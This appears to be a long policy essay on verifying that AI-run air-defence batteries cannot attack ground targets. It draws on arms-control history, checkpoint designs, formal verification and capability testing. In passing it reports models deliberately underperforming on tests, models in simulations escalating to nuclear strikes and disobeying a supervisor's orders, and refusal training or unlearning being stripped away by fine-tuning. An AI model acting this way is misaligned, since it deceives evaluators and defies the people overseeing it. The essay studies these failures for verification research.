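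Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), neither side could give an air-defence missile, launcher or radar the ability to counter long-range missiles, or test one "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define that phrase, but the United States gave its own reading in the accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An interceptor would count as tested in this way if, for example, it flew against a target that moved like a long-range missile, or climbed higher than the targets air defences are meant to intercept.

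American officials also had a rule of thumb, the "Foster Box", named after a Pentagon research director. Tests against targets faster than 2 km per second or above 40 km in altitude fell outside the box and called for a closer legal review. By the 1990s these limits were out of date, because several countries had shorter-range missiles that flew faster and farther than the limits had allowed for, and the United States wanted to defend against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) describes the new limits that the United States and Russia agreed on in 1997. Interceptors slower than 3 km per second would be exempt from the treaty's limits if neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 km per second or with ranges above 3,500 km. Faster interceptors would have a similar limit on test targets, but each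 country would judge for itself whether its system complied. The 1997 limits never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

The parties controlled radars by size and position. They measured a radar's "potential" by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. They allowed phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to exceed a potential of three million only for a few uses, such as early warning or tracking objects in space. A radar with an average power of 30,000 watts and a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at that limit. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there can detect an incoming attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

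### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and pointed north-east across 4,600 km of Soviet territory. When the United States raised the matter in July 1983, Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

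American negotiators rejected this partly because of the antenna's angle. According to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains their instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, the tilt suited watching the horizon at long range, as an early-warning radar must. The radar would seldom see satellites in medium or high orbits, and it could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. But it filled a large gap in the Soviet warning network.

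Soviet officials knew the complaint was justified. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official working on arms control, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Moscow nevertheless spent years looking for a way to keep the radar. It offered to remove the electronics if the United States promised to follow a strict reading of the treaty for ten more years. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* objected that the location was a violation with or without electronics. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also proposed an international space centre on the site, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

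The U.S. government insisted that the radar be demolished. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) argued that such radars "take years to build" and were a key part of any nationwide defence. Limiting them was therefore useful, since a state that started building early would gain a lead its rivals could not quickly match. Construction stopped in October 1988. A year later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers began taking it down around May 1990, the Washington Post reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

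The rule on siting worked, because it let the United States point to a violation before the radar was operating. The evidence even persuaded people who wanted the treaty to survive. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that prominent supporters of arms control dismissed the Soviet explanation. But the violation was a poor guide to Soviet intentions. American hardliners took it as a sign that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war, though the radar was for early warning. Krepon, drawing on two former Soviet experts, says the military chose the site mainly to save money, because a legal one in the far north had a harsh climate and no infrastructure.

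The American delegation doubted that a radar's appearance could show its purpose. When Soviet negotiators proposed sorting radars into types by their visible features, the delegation was instructed to reply that this would yield "only ambiguous conclusions". The rule that warning radars be "oriented outward" was also open to dispute. American PAVE PAWS warning radars covered 240 of 360 degrees, and the delegation's instructions included an answer in case Soviet negotiators asked whether the phrase still meant anything. The Soviet side also objected to new American radars in Greenland and Britain. The United States replied that it was only modernising stations that were there before the treaty.

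### Sensors that find targets as well as attackers

Sensors are ambiguous because the same measurements can serve different purposes. A radar that tracks an incoming rocket measures its position several times and fits a curve through the points. The curve shows where the rocket will land, so people there can take shelter, but it also shows where the launcher is, and armies use this to aim their own artillery. In 1970 the United States complained that Soviet Hen House warning radars had "significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. It said it would object if the Soviet Union put more air-defence missiles around them.

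Lowering the sensor's resolution does not solve the problem, because many of the objects a defender has to see are smaller than the ones an attacker looks for. A half-metre drone 5 km away fills the same angle in a camera's view as a 5-metre truck 50 km away. A camera sharp enough to find the drone can therefore also find the truck, if nothing blocks the view.

On the ground, the curve of the earth usually does stand in the way. Over flat land a radar can see to a distance, in kilometres, of roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* is the height of its antenna and *b* the height of the target, both in metres. With an antenna 10 metres up, it can see an airliner at 10,000 metres from more than 400 km away but a 3-metre truck from only about 20 km. If the owner mounts the same radar on an aircraft at 10,000 metres, it can see the truck from more than 400 km away too. Inspectors can verify that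 a sensor is fixed to the ground, and this limits its view of ground targets more reliably than any setting on its computer. (Some radars see past the horizon by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but their antennas are so large that satellites can find them.)

Siting rules work for a radar the size of Krasnoyarsk, which cannot move and takes years to build, but they work badly for small sensors. In the 1980s the Soviet Union moved two kinds of radar, which the United States called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, from a missile-defence test range to an electronics plant near Gomel. The United States considered this a violation, and American officials visited the plant in December 1987, but afterwards the United States still could not account for a third Pawn Shop. Satellites and a visit could not settle where one truck-sized radar had gone, and they would do no better with thousands of cameras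 on poles, vehicles and drones.

A satellite has no fixed site, since its orbit takes it over friend and enemy alike. The ABM Treaty dealt with moving equipment by prohibiting missile-defence components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and both governments understood this to ban any component that was not permanently fixed. Few armed forces could accept such a ban on ordinary air defence today, because a radar that stays in one place is easy to bomb. For small or moving sensors, inspectors have to examine the networks to find out where the data goes.

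### Aegis Ashore

Launchers raise a similar problem when they are built to fire several kinds of missile. Aegis Ashore is the land version of the American naval missile-defence system. It uses the same radar, command systems and vertical launchers as the ships, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ashore*. The United States planned a site in Romania and another in Poland, each with 24 SM-3 interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles in space.

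Russia complained about the launcher, the Mk-41. On ships it fires both SM-3s and Tomahawks, which are cruise missiles for attacking ground targets. The INF Treaty allowed Tomahawks at sea but banned land-based launchers for missiles of that range. The Arms Control Association reported that when Russia made the charge in 2014, it was unclear whether the United States would alter the launcher to exclude Tomahawks. The Russian foreign ministry later called the deployment a "flagrant violation", according to the news agency APA. Some Americans thought the concern reasonable, including the weapons scientist Postol (2019), who argued in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty* that the sites could store and launch Tomahawks.

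The United States argued that a launcher legally broke the treaty only if it had launched a prohibited missile from land, and that the Mk-41 had never done so while the treaty was in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* accepts this argument. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, also made a technical argument in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. He said the site might look like the system on a cruiser but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment for launching a land-attack missile. The State Department repeated this technical argument in December 2017.

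On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile more than 500 km from a Mk-41 launcher on land. President Vladimir Putin said that using the Aegis Ashore missile defense site in Romania the same way "only requires software tweaks", according to the Associated Press' *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response* (2019). A Pentagon spokesperson told Janes that the system tested was not the same as Aegis Ashore.

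The test proved that the launcher could fire a Tomahawk from land if the rest of the equipment was there. It did not prove Putin's claim that a deployed site needed only new software, because the Pentagon used a separate test rig. It also did not show how long adding the missing hardware in Romania would take, the fact that mattered most to Russia. Inspectors might have been able to estimate this by examining the site, but no inspection took place.

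An SM-3 interceptor and a Tomahawk cruise missile are both a little over 6 metres long and about half a metre wide, so a tube that holds one has room for the other, and measuring the tubes would not have ruled out Tomahawks. The United States could have designed a land launcher that the Tomahawk's canister would not fit, but it would have lost the savings from using the ships' equipment and the flexibility that Congress valued. *Aegis Ashore*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Congress asked the Pentagon in 2015 to study adding air-defence missiles at the sites, possibly in some of the launch cells.

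In January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss ways to confirm that neither site held Tomahawks. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choosing (Arms Control Association, *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*). Visits could have shown what was in the launch tubes on a given day, but not how quickly the contents could be changed. They might not have satisfied Moscow anyway. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that Putin objected mainly to having American missile defences in Europe, regardless of what they could fire.

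### Measuring the example battery

The dispute suggests that the host of the 50 example batteries should build launcher tubes that only just hold the declared interceptor. A larger missile would not fit, and inspectors could check the tubes' size with a tape measure. They would also need the dimensions of the host's other missiles, in case one of them fits.

The interceptor's range takes more work to check. Inspectors could choose a few of the 1,200 interceptors at random, weigh them, and watch the host fire their motors on a test stand that records the thrust. They could then calculate the top speed from the weight and thrust. Suppose it is 700 metres per second. If there were no air, a missile launched at that speed at the best angle would travel *v*²/*g* = 700² ÷ 9.8, or about 50 km. Air resistance shortens the flight a great deal, and the Soviet Grad artillery rocket, which reaches about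 the same speed, travels about 20 km.

An interceptor that cannot hit anything more than 15 km away on any flight path therefore has to be slower than a Grad rocket or have more drag. Many missiles with an advertised range of 15 km against aircraft would fail this test. The parties could avoid arguing about drag by keeping a 700-metre-per-second interceptor at least 50 km from the border, where it would fall short even without air resistance. Inspectors would still have to check that its fins were too small to let it glide farther.

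The draft requires launchers to stay 20 km from the border, which puts it only 5 km out of their range. If the launchers are on trucks, a crew driving at 40 km per hour could bring the border within range in under eight minutes. With a limit of 100 km, the same drive would take about two hours, which is still short notice for anyone relying on satellites that pass overhead a few times a day. Bolting the launchers to concrete would give more warning, provided the host had no spare trucks that could carry them.

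With these changes, physical checks can support the draft's sentences about the launchers and the sites. They also partly support the sentence about sharing target data, because inspectors can confirm that a ground-based battery can detect little beyond its horizon. They cannot show what the model recognises, whether the computer will order a launch against a truck 10 km away, or whether all 50 batteries run the same software.

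### What the limits cost the defence

A host could object that every one of these limits also weakens its defence. Members of the US Congress raised a similar objection to the 1997 agreements with Russia, fearing that the United States would hold back its own missile defences to avoid long arguments over compliance. The Clinton administration insisted that no American programme would suffer. The Soviet military broke the treaty at Krasnoyarsk because the permitted sites were much worse.

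In the example, an interceptor with a 15 km reach can protect at most about 700 square kilometres, so 50 batteries can cover at most about 35,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Belgium. Doubling the reach would quadruple the area each battery can protect, so 13 batteries could cover the same territory. The host can make up for short reach by buying more batteries, and the extra expense may be worthwhile if Drexler is right that AI will make weapons cheap to produce in quantity.

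More batteries would not solve every problem, however. Interceptors that cannot reach across the border cannot hit a bomber that stays on the other side, and modern glide bombs can travel 50 km or more. These batteries would also not protect the strip of land nearest the border, which would be at least 5 km wide under the draft. Tilting the radar permanently upward so that it cannot detect trucks would also prevent it from detecting low-flying drones and cruise missiles.

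The host could ask its rival to base bombers farther back in exchange. Satellites could check this, but a bomber covers 200 km in about 15 minutes, so the host would gain little time. A state that faces glide bombs will probably want interceptors that reach well into its neighbour's airspace. Its promise not to use them against ground targets will then depend on the computers that command them.

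## Tracing what the AI is able to command

If a battery's AI model can reach the launchers only through a component that inspectors can read, the inspectors could check which of the model's outputs can lead to a launch. They would not need to know what the model recognises, so the host could keep the model secret.

### Zones and checkpoints

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed such a scheme for drones and other military machines. It would treat a weapon as a set of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, and inspectors would examine only those relevant to the rule. Earlier writers had assumed that inspectors would need all of a weapon's software, since any part they had not seen might contain an AI program that could fire it. Few governments would allow such access, and inspectors could not understand much of the code anyway.

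The parties first agree on which function the rule covers, such as releasing a weapon, and which subsystem performs it. The host opens the code or hardware of that subsystem to inspectors, making it a "verification zone". The rest can stay closed in "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that every closed zone contains AI. This lets the host keep its secrets without having to prove anything about them.

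Inspectors then check that the open zone contains no AI and trace each of its inputs back to the source. On a drone, the weapon-release subsystem would be open and the fuel-management subsystem closed. If a fire command can arrive from a closed zone, inspectors must assume an AI could send it, and the drone fails. It passes if fire commands can come only from open subsystems that lead back to a human operator.

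The host can stop all information from crossing from closed zones to open ones by leaving out the wire between them, but some information usually has to cross. In that case, the host can install a checkpoint, a small component that receives every command to the weapon and blocks those from sources without permission. Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI send the weapon coordinates but not an instruction to fire. Sending every command through one place could slow the weapon down, but inspectors may then have only a short program to understand.

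The scheme is a design proposal, and there is no public record of anyone building it into a weapon. Mittelsteadt accepts that the subsystems of many existing weapons are too interconnected to separate easily, and he expects states to introduce zones gradually as they develop new equipment. He calls for research into suitable designs and their effect on speed and security.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers a closely related proof. A neutral agent would study a weapon's hardware and confirm that the AI cannot access functions such as firing. Harack and colleagues think this is technically possible but doubt that states would accept it, because of the transparency-security tradeoff.

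Mittelsteadt's scheme also has a gap in how it treats the operating system, which divides a computer's memory and processor time among its programs. He suggests leaving it in a closed zone because states guard it closely. But an operating system can normally read and alter any program it runs, so a checkpoint running on a secret one would prove very little, however clear the checkpoint's own code was. The host would have to put the checkpoint on a separate small computer or run it on an operating system that inspectors can also read.

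His checkpoints are also meant to show whether a human or a machine gives the order to fire. The draft claim does not depend on which one gives it, so the example battery's checkpoint has to apply the same rule about targets to every launch command.

### A checkpoint for the example battery

Suppose the host puts a small separate computer on the only cable between the control computer and the launchers. The model can propose any target, but the launchers fire only if the target's position and movement satisfy three rules.

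| Rule | Test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne | At least 30 metres above a stored map of the ground, and moving at 15 metres per second or more | A truck on a high bridge passes, and a drone flying at 20 metres is safe from the battery |
| Inbound | Its present course would take it within 5 km of the protected site | An aircraft can stay 6 km away or turn in at the last moment |
| Inside a fixed volume | The interceptor would meet it within 15 km of the battery's declared position | If the host moves the battery, the volume moves too, unless the checkpoint can work out its own location |

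Applying the inbound rule requires only simple geometry. An aircraft 8 km east and 6 km north of the protected site, flying due west, gets nearer for a while, but on that course it never comes closer than 6 km, so the battery could not fire at it.

Checking only the launch command would not be enough, because many interceptors receive corrections in flight. A control computer could get approval to fire at a real drone and then steer the missile into a convoy. The corrections must therefore also pass through the checkpoint.

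Fixed rules of this kind already exist in civilian equipment. Harack and colleagues mention consumer satellite-navigation receivers, which must shut down above a set speed or altitude so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles.

All three rules depend on data about the target, which is the design's main weakness. If the checkpoint gets the target's height from the control computer, software on that computer can label a truck as a drone at 500 metres, and the checkpoint will let the command through.

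The host could instead run a cable straight from the radar to the checkpoint. The checkpoint needs only a target's distance and angle above the horizon to estimate its height. Something 10 km away at an angle of 2 degrees is about 350 metres up. But an error of 0.2 degrees at that distance changes the estimate by about 35 metres, enough to make a truck on the ground appear to be above a 30-metre limit. The inspectors would also have to establish that the radar's output matches its measurements, and the host will be reluctant to let them examine the radar's software.

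A better safeguard would make false data useless to the host. If the interceptor gets its aim point only from the checkpoint, the false height that gets the launch approved also sends the missile 500 metres above the truck. A smaller false height might still work, because a warhead that explodes 31 metres above a truck may damage it. The minimum height for approval therefore has to exceed the warhead's reach. The missile's own seeker might also find the truck in the last seconds of flight, but inspectors can test a sample seeker for that.

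### Proving the checkpoint's code correct

Inspectors could read a few hundred lines of checkpoint code, but they might miss a mistake, and testing would not reliably find it. If the checkpoint takes three 32-bit inputs, there are 2⁹⁶ possible combinations. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

In formal verification, programmers state in mathematical terms what the program must do, for example that it never passes a launch command for a target less than 30 metres up. They then construct a proof that the code meets this specification for every possible input, and another program checks each step of the proof. This suits rivals because inspectors can run the proof checker on their own computer instead of trusting the host's mathematicians.

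The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps a computer's other programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) compares the effort that went into seL4 with the effort that went into other projects.

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 person-years |
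| CertiKOS, which lets several operating systems share a computer | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt, which confines untrusted code in a web browser | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 person-years |

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine more on its tools. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the team found 160 bugs in the code, 16 by testing and 144 during formal verification. The finished kernel passed messages about 10% more slowly than an unverified competitor. A checkpoint would probably be closer in size to RockSalt than to seL4, so one or two person-years seems a reasonable guess.

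AI has since reduced the labour. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Anthropic's Claude to verify xv6, a small kernel written for teaching. The AI agents ran for 2,153 hours, and the subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) says the verification of seL4 involves about 70,000 separate proof goals and calls the fees for AI proof agents prohibitive. The papers differ partly because the xv6 researchers paid a flat subscription, while the other paper considers fees for each request. A government buying 50 air-defence batteries could afford the work under either pricing scheme.

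### The helicopter trials

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested whether software of this kind could withstand attack. It began by giving professional hackers six weeks and the source code. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

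DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) recounts that researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The hackers had another six weeks with the source code and failed to break in. In the next phase, the researchers used seL4 to separate the camera software from the communications and mission software on both aircraft. This time the hackers started with full control of the camera software. They wrecked the quadcopter's camera program in flight but could not get into anything else, and the aircraft kept flying.

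The last phase is the closest precedent for the battery's fixed volume. The researchers added a geofence, a program that overrides the others to keep an aircraft inside a set area, and proved the helicopter's version correct. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter stayed inside its zone even when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera came with malicious software already installed. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a whole mission under attack from malicious camera software and an infected USB stick, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

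These results are impressive, but the programme protected an owner from intruders. It assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not physically reach it. In arms control, the suspected cheat owns the hardware and can physically tamper with it. A proof shows what a piece of code does, but inspectors still need other methods, such as hashes or monitoring a chip's emissions, to show that the battery is running that code.

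The autopilot on DARPA's quadcopter also illustrates the problem of false data. It rejected malformed messages and those from unauthorised senders, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that a correctly formed message could still do harm if the protocol allowed it. The paper adds that few people have adopted the autopilot, though DARPA says it has successfully applied the programme's tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

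A proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. A few were in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, in a part that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. A checkpoint could fail in the same way. If its specification says "height above sea level" instead of "height above the ground", the proof will succeed but the battery will be able to fire at trucks on a plateau.

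### Looking for AI chips

A government that refuses to show inspectors its code could let them examine the hardware instead. AI models do huge numbers of simple multiplications, and specialised chips do many of them at once. Mittelsteadt suggests that if a weapon-release subsystem has no such chip, and no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably does not control it. He calls this a "first pass" to pick out systems that need closer inspection. He cited a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be of a type used only for AI.

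Ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly, and Mittelsteadt warned that they might be enough for a small drone. Efficient models widen this problem. A compact image-recognition model needs about 300 million multiplications per picture, so a processor that does 10 billion a second can handle more than 30 pictures a second. A model that sorts radar tracks by speed and height may need only a few thousand multiplications per track. Many phone and laptop processors also have AI circuits on the same piece of silicon as everything else, where an inspector cannot see them.

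Mittelsteadt replies that an expensive weapon has to react quickly, so its owner will pay for the fastest chips. That is persuasive for a large drone steering itself between buildings, but less so for an air-defense battery tracking a dozen aircraft across an open sky.

The host has already declared that the battery's control computer runs AI, so finding an AI chip there would prove nothing. Inspecting the interceptors' chips would be more useful. Harack and colleagues describe a proof that a device has too little processing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. The simplest test is of memory. An image-recognition model with 3.5 million weights takes up 3.5 megabytes even at one byte per weight, so an interceptor whose computer has 256 kilobytes of memory could not use that model to pick out a truck after launch.

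However, a cruder model would still fit within the memory limit, and researchers keep finding ways to do the same task with less memory. The parties would therefore have to revise the limit from time to time, as the United States and Russia tried to do with the speed limits for missile-defence tests.

### Orders and data from outside the battery

Even if inspectors found no AI in a battery, a remote automated system could still send it the command to fire. Harack and colleagues raise this as a way around their first proof, but reply that it puts the host at a disadvantage. The weapon has to stay in contact with the remote system, which limits its range and independence, and an enemy can jam the radio link.

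The drawback is serious for a drone far from home but small for a battery fixed to the ground, which the host can connect by buried cable. A signal takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel 500 km through optical fibre, and a missile flying at 700 metres per second moves less than 2 metres in that time.

The checkpoint protects the battery better than the threat of jamming does, because it applies the same rules to a launch command whether it comes from the next room or from 500 km away.

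Command software that serves both defensive and offensive units is a bigger problem, and the United States is moving towards it. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere, with AI sorting the incoming data for commanders. One of the strategy's priorities is to include nuclear command and control. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) reports that the Navy, whose ships carry both interceptors and Tomahawks, is working towards a single combat system whose software is not tied to particular hardware. Neither source identifies a defensive battery that takes orders from the same program as a strike unit, but integration on this scale makes that likely.

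A host could not honestly call such a shared program defensive, and it could not open the program to inspectors without exposing its strike forces. Mittelsteadt's approach would still let inspectors learn what the program can make the battery do, but not what it does for the host's bombers. They could leave the program in a closed zone, assume the worst about it, and check only what passes between it and the battery.

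Outgoing data is harder to control than incoming commands. The draft forbids the battery to send target data to other weapons, but a target's position takes very little data. Locating a rocket launcher to within 10 metres in a square 100 km on each side takes 27 bits, less than four letters of ordinary text. The host could hide those bits in a routine status report or in the exact timing of the battery's reports. seL4 would not necessarily prevent this, because its proofs do not cover signals sent through timing, as *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges.

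The parties could insist on a one-way link, with a transmitter at headquarters and only a receiver at the battery. Inspectors could check the equipment by eye. The battery could then receive warnings over the link but not send anything back, although its crew could presumably still send information by telephone.

Such a link would weaken the defence, because modern air-defence units rely on sharing what they detect. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, for example, connects different kinds of sensors and launchers, and it completed its 34th successful missile flight test in July 2026, according to the WebWire press release *Tested and Trusted*. The current draft would prohibit such sharing. The parties could relax it to let the 50 declared batteries share data on a network with no outgoing connections, but a single hidden connection could then leak data from all 50.

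### Rewiring after the visit

After the inspectors leave, a technician could run a second cable around the checkpoint in an afternoon. Later inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence or the wreckage of a captured weapon might reveal the change, according to Harack and colleagues, but a rival that relied on wreckage would find out only after the fighting had started.

The host could make rewiring slower by building part of the check into the interceptors. Each missile's motor would ignite only after receiving a code that the checkpoint alone could generate. To bypass the checkpoint, the host would then have to alter the missiles, all 1,200 to convert the whole force. Inspectors could test a few at random to confirm that they did not ignite without the code. Both sides would have to watch the checkpoint generate its secret key, because a host that kept a copy could produce the codes itself.

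The host would fear that the rival, by tampering with the checkpoint or obtaining the key, might be able to stop every battery from firing at the start of a war. Even if the checkpoint were secure, the rival would know to send its drones in below 30 metres. The host cannot keep that limit secret, because the rival wants to verify it.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. That may be too pessimistic for a battery designed around a checkpoint from the start. seL4 is already public, and the two governments could publish the checkpoint's code as well, so the host would reveal little about its model. The host would still have to show inspectors the wiring and some of the radar, and persuade them that it could not replace either quickly. If the inspectors doubted that, they would want to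 know how much the model could do without the checkpoint.

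## Testing what the model can do

The draft claim is that the battery's model cannot pick out vehicles, ships or buildings as targets, even after fine-tuning up to an agreed cost. This claim matters most if the checkpoint fails, or if the host secretly passes the battery's camera images to a longer-range weapon. To check it, inspectors have to give the model offensive tasks and measure how well it performs them.

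### Designing the test

The parties would first list offensive tasks. For the battery, these might include finding a parked truck in a camera image, telling a warship from a ferry, following a convoy by radar and ranking buildings by military value. Engineers would then build simulated scenarios with computer-generated versions of the radar and camera data that the battery would receive. Some scenarios would contain ground targets and others would be empty.

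The testers would try to find the most the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They could reword its instructions, change its settings, connect it to other software or fine-tune it.

The parties should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because afterwards each side will argue for the figure that suits it. They might agree that the model fails if it finds more than 10% of the vehicles while raising false alarms in no more than 1% of the empty scenes. A program guessing at random would find about 1% of the vehicles at that false-alarm rate.

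| Question | How testers would answer it | Finding that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | Run it exactly as the host delivered it | It proposes firing at a truck |
| What can it do? | Change its instructions, settings and inputs, and reinterpret its output | Its output separates trucks from empty ground better than the agreed mark |
| What could it do after cheap further training? | Fine-tune it on labelled pictures of trucks up to the cost limit, then test again | It beats the agreed mark within the limit |

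A model can sometimes be used to detect objects it has no label for. Suppose a model must label everything as a bird, an airliner, a drone or a missile. As delivered, it will never report a truck. But if it labels almost every truck "drone" and almost every empty road "bird", anyone who knows this can use it to detect trucks. Engineers could also replace the network's last layer, which turns its internal measurements into named categories, and fine-tune the network to use the label "truck".

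Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model performed far below its ability. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They then turned down one element of its internal activity, associated with refusing requests, and accuracy rose to 93%. A tester who saw only the 48% would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

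A claim that a model is only defensive must also hold after cheap further training. Harack and colleagues advise treating any test result as a lower bound on ability, since users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release. They also warn that several models that look harmless may be capable of more when linked together. Inspectors should therefore test the battery's software as a whole as well as the model alone.

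A poorly designed test can also make a model look more capable than it is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used set of four-choice biology questions, against 25% for random guessing. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Simulated scenes can contain similar giveaways. If every scene with a truck also has a road, a model that detects roads will seem to detect trucks.

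The host also has reason to worry that the scenarios could reveal what its model can recognise. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors could use a secret test to find out whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The rival could similarly include the simulated echo of its newest cruise missile to learn whether the battery ignores it. But if the host reads the scenarios beforehand, it can prepare the model for them. The host could hand over the model first and let experts from neutral states screen the scenarios, but both sides would then have to trust the experts.

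### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose inspectors run the model as delivered through 3,000 independent scenarios and it never proposes firing at anything on the ground. If the true rate of such proposals is *p* per scenario, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number *n* of scenarios with no such proposals, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

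Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many objects the batteries sort. If each of the 50 batteries sorts 200 objects a day, together they sort 10,000, and a rate of 0.1% would allow ten prohibited proposals a day. To show that the whole force would make fewer than one a year, inspectors would need about 11 million trials without a prohibited proposal. A computer could run that many on a small model, but somebody would have to design scenarios varied enough to make so many trials informative.

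The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. If engineers produce 3,000 of them by changing the weather in 30 recordings, the model may respond similarly to every version of a recording. In the worst case, the inspectors have only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

Allowing retests also weakens the result. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of a clean record. If the host may submit 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The parties therefore need to limit the number of attempts or count the failures.

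Even if a model passes every test, testers learn little about behaviour that the host has reserved for rare circumstances. If those circumstances arise in one scenario in a million, 3,000 random scenarios have about a 0.3% chance of including them. If the testers' simulator never produces them, running more trials will not help.

### Why a general-purpose model would fail

A general-purpose model would fail the battery's test even before fine-tuning, because its broad training teaches it to recognise trucks.

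The model would also have many abilities that the testers had not thought to list. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which researchers had five off-the-shelf language models act as national decision-makers, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. None of these were specialised military models, yet all could take part in planning a war.

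A host might train its general-purpose model to refuse offensive requests. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. Refusals may be useful against a member of the public who can only use a chat window, but they give a rival very little assurance about a government that holds the weights.

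The host could still use a general-purpose model in a defensive battery. It would have to base its claim that the battery is only defensive on the checkpoint, the wiring and the interceptors' range, rather than on any limit to what the model can recognise.

### Removing knowledge after training

Researchers have tried to make models less capable in chosen subjects, mostly to stop members of the public from using them to develop biological weapons. One method, unlearning, alters a finished model's weights to damage particular knowledge while leaving the rest alone. It takes little computing power, and at first the results look good.

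Removing hazardous knowledge from a model rarely works for long. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model treated with RMU, a leading removal method. Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, all unrelated to the hazardous subject, brought most of the knowledge back. The survey reports that existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested RMU, another earlier method and a new one on a language model with seven billion weights. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text returned the models treated with the earlier methods to their original biology scores. The new method held up better against Wikipedia text but failed against training on documents about the removed subject.

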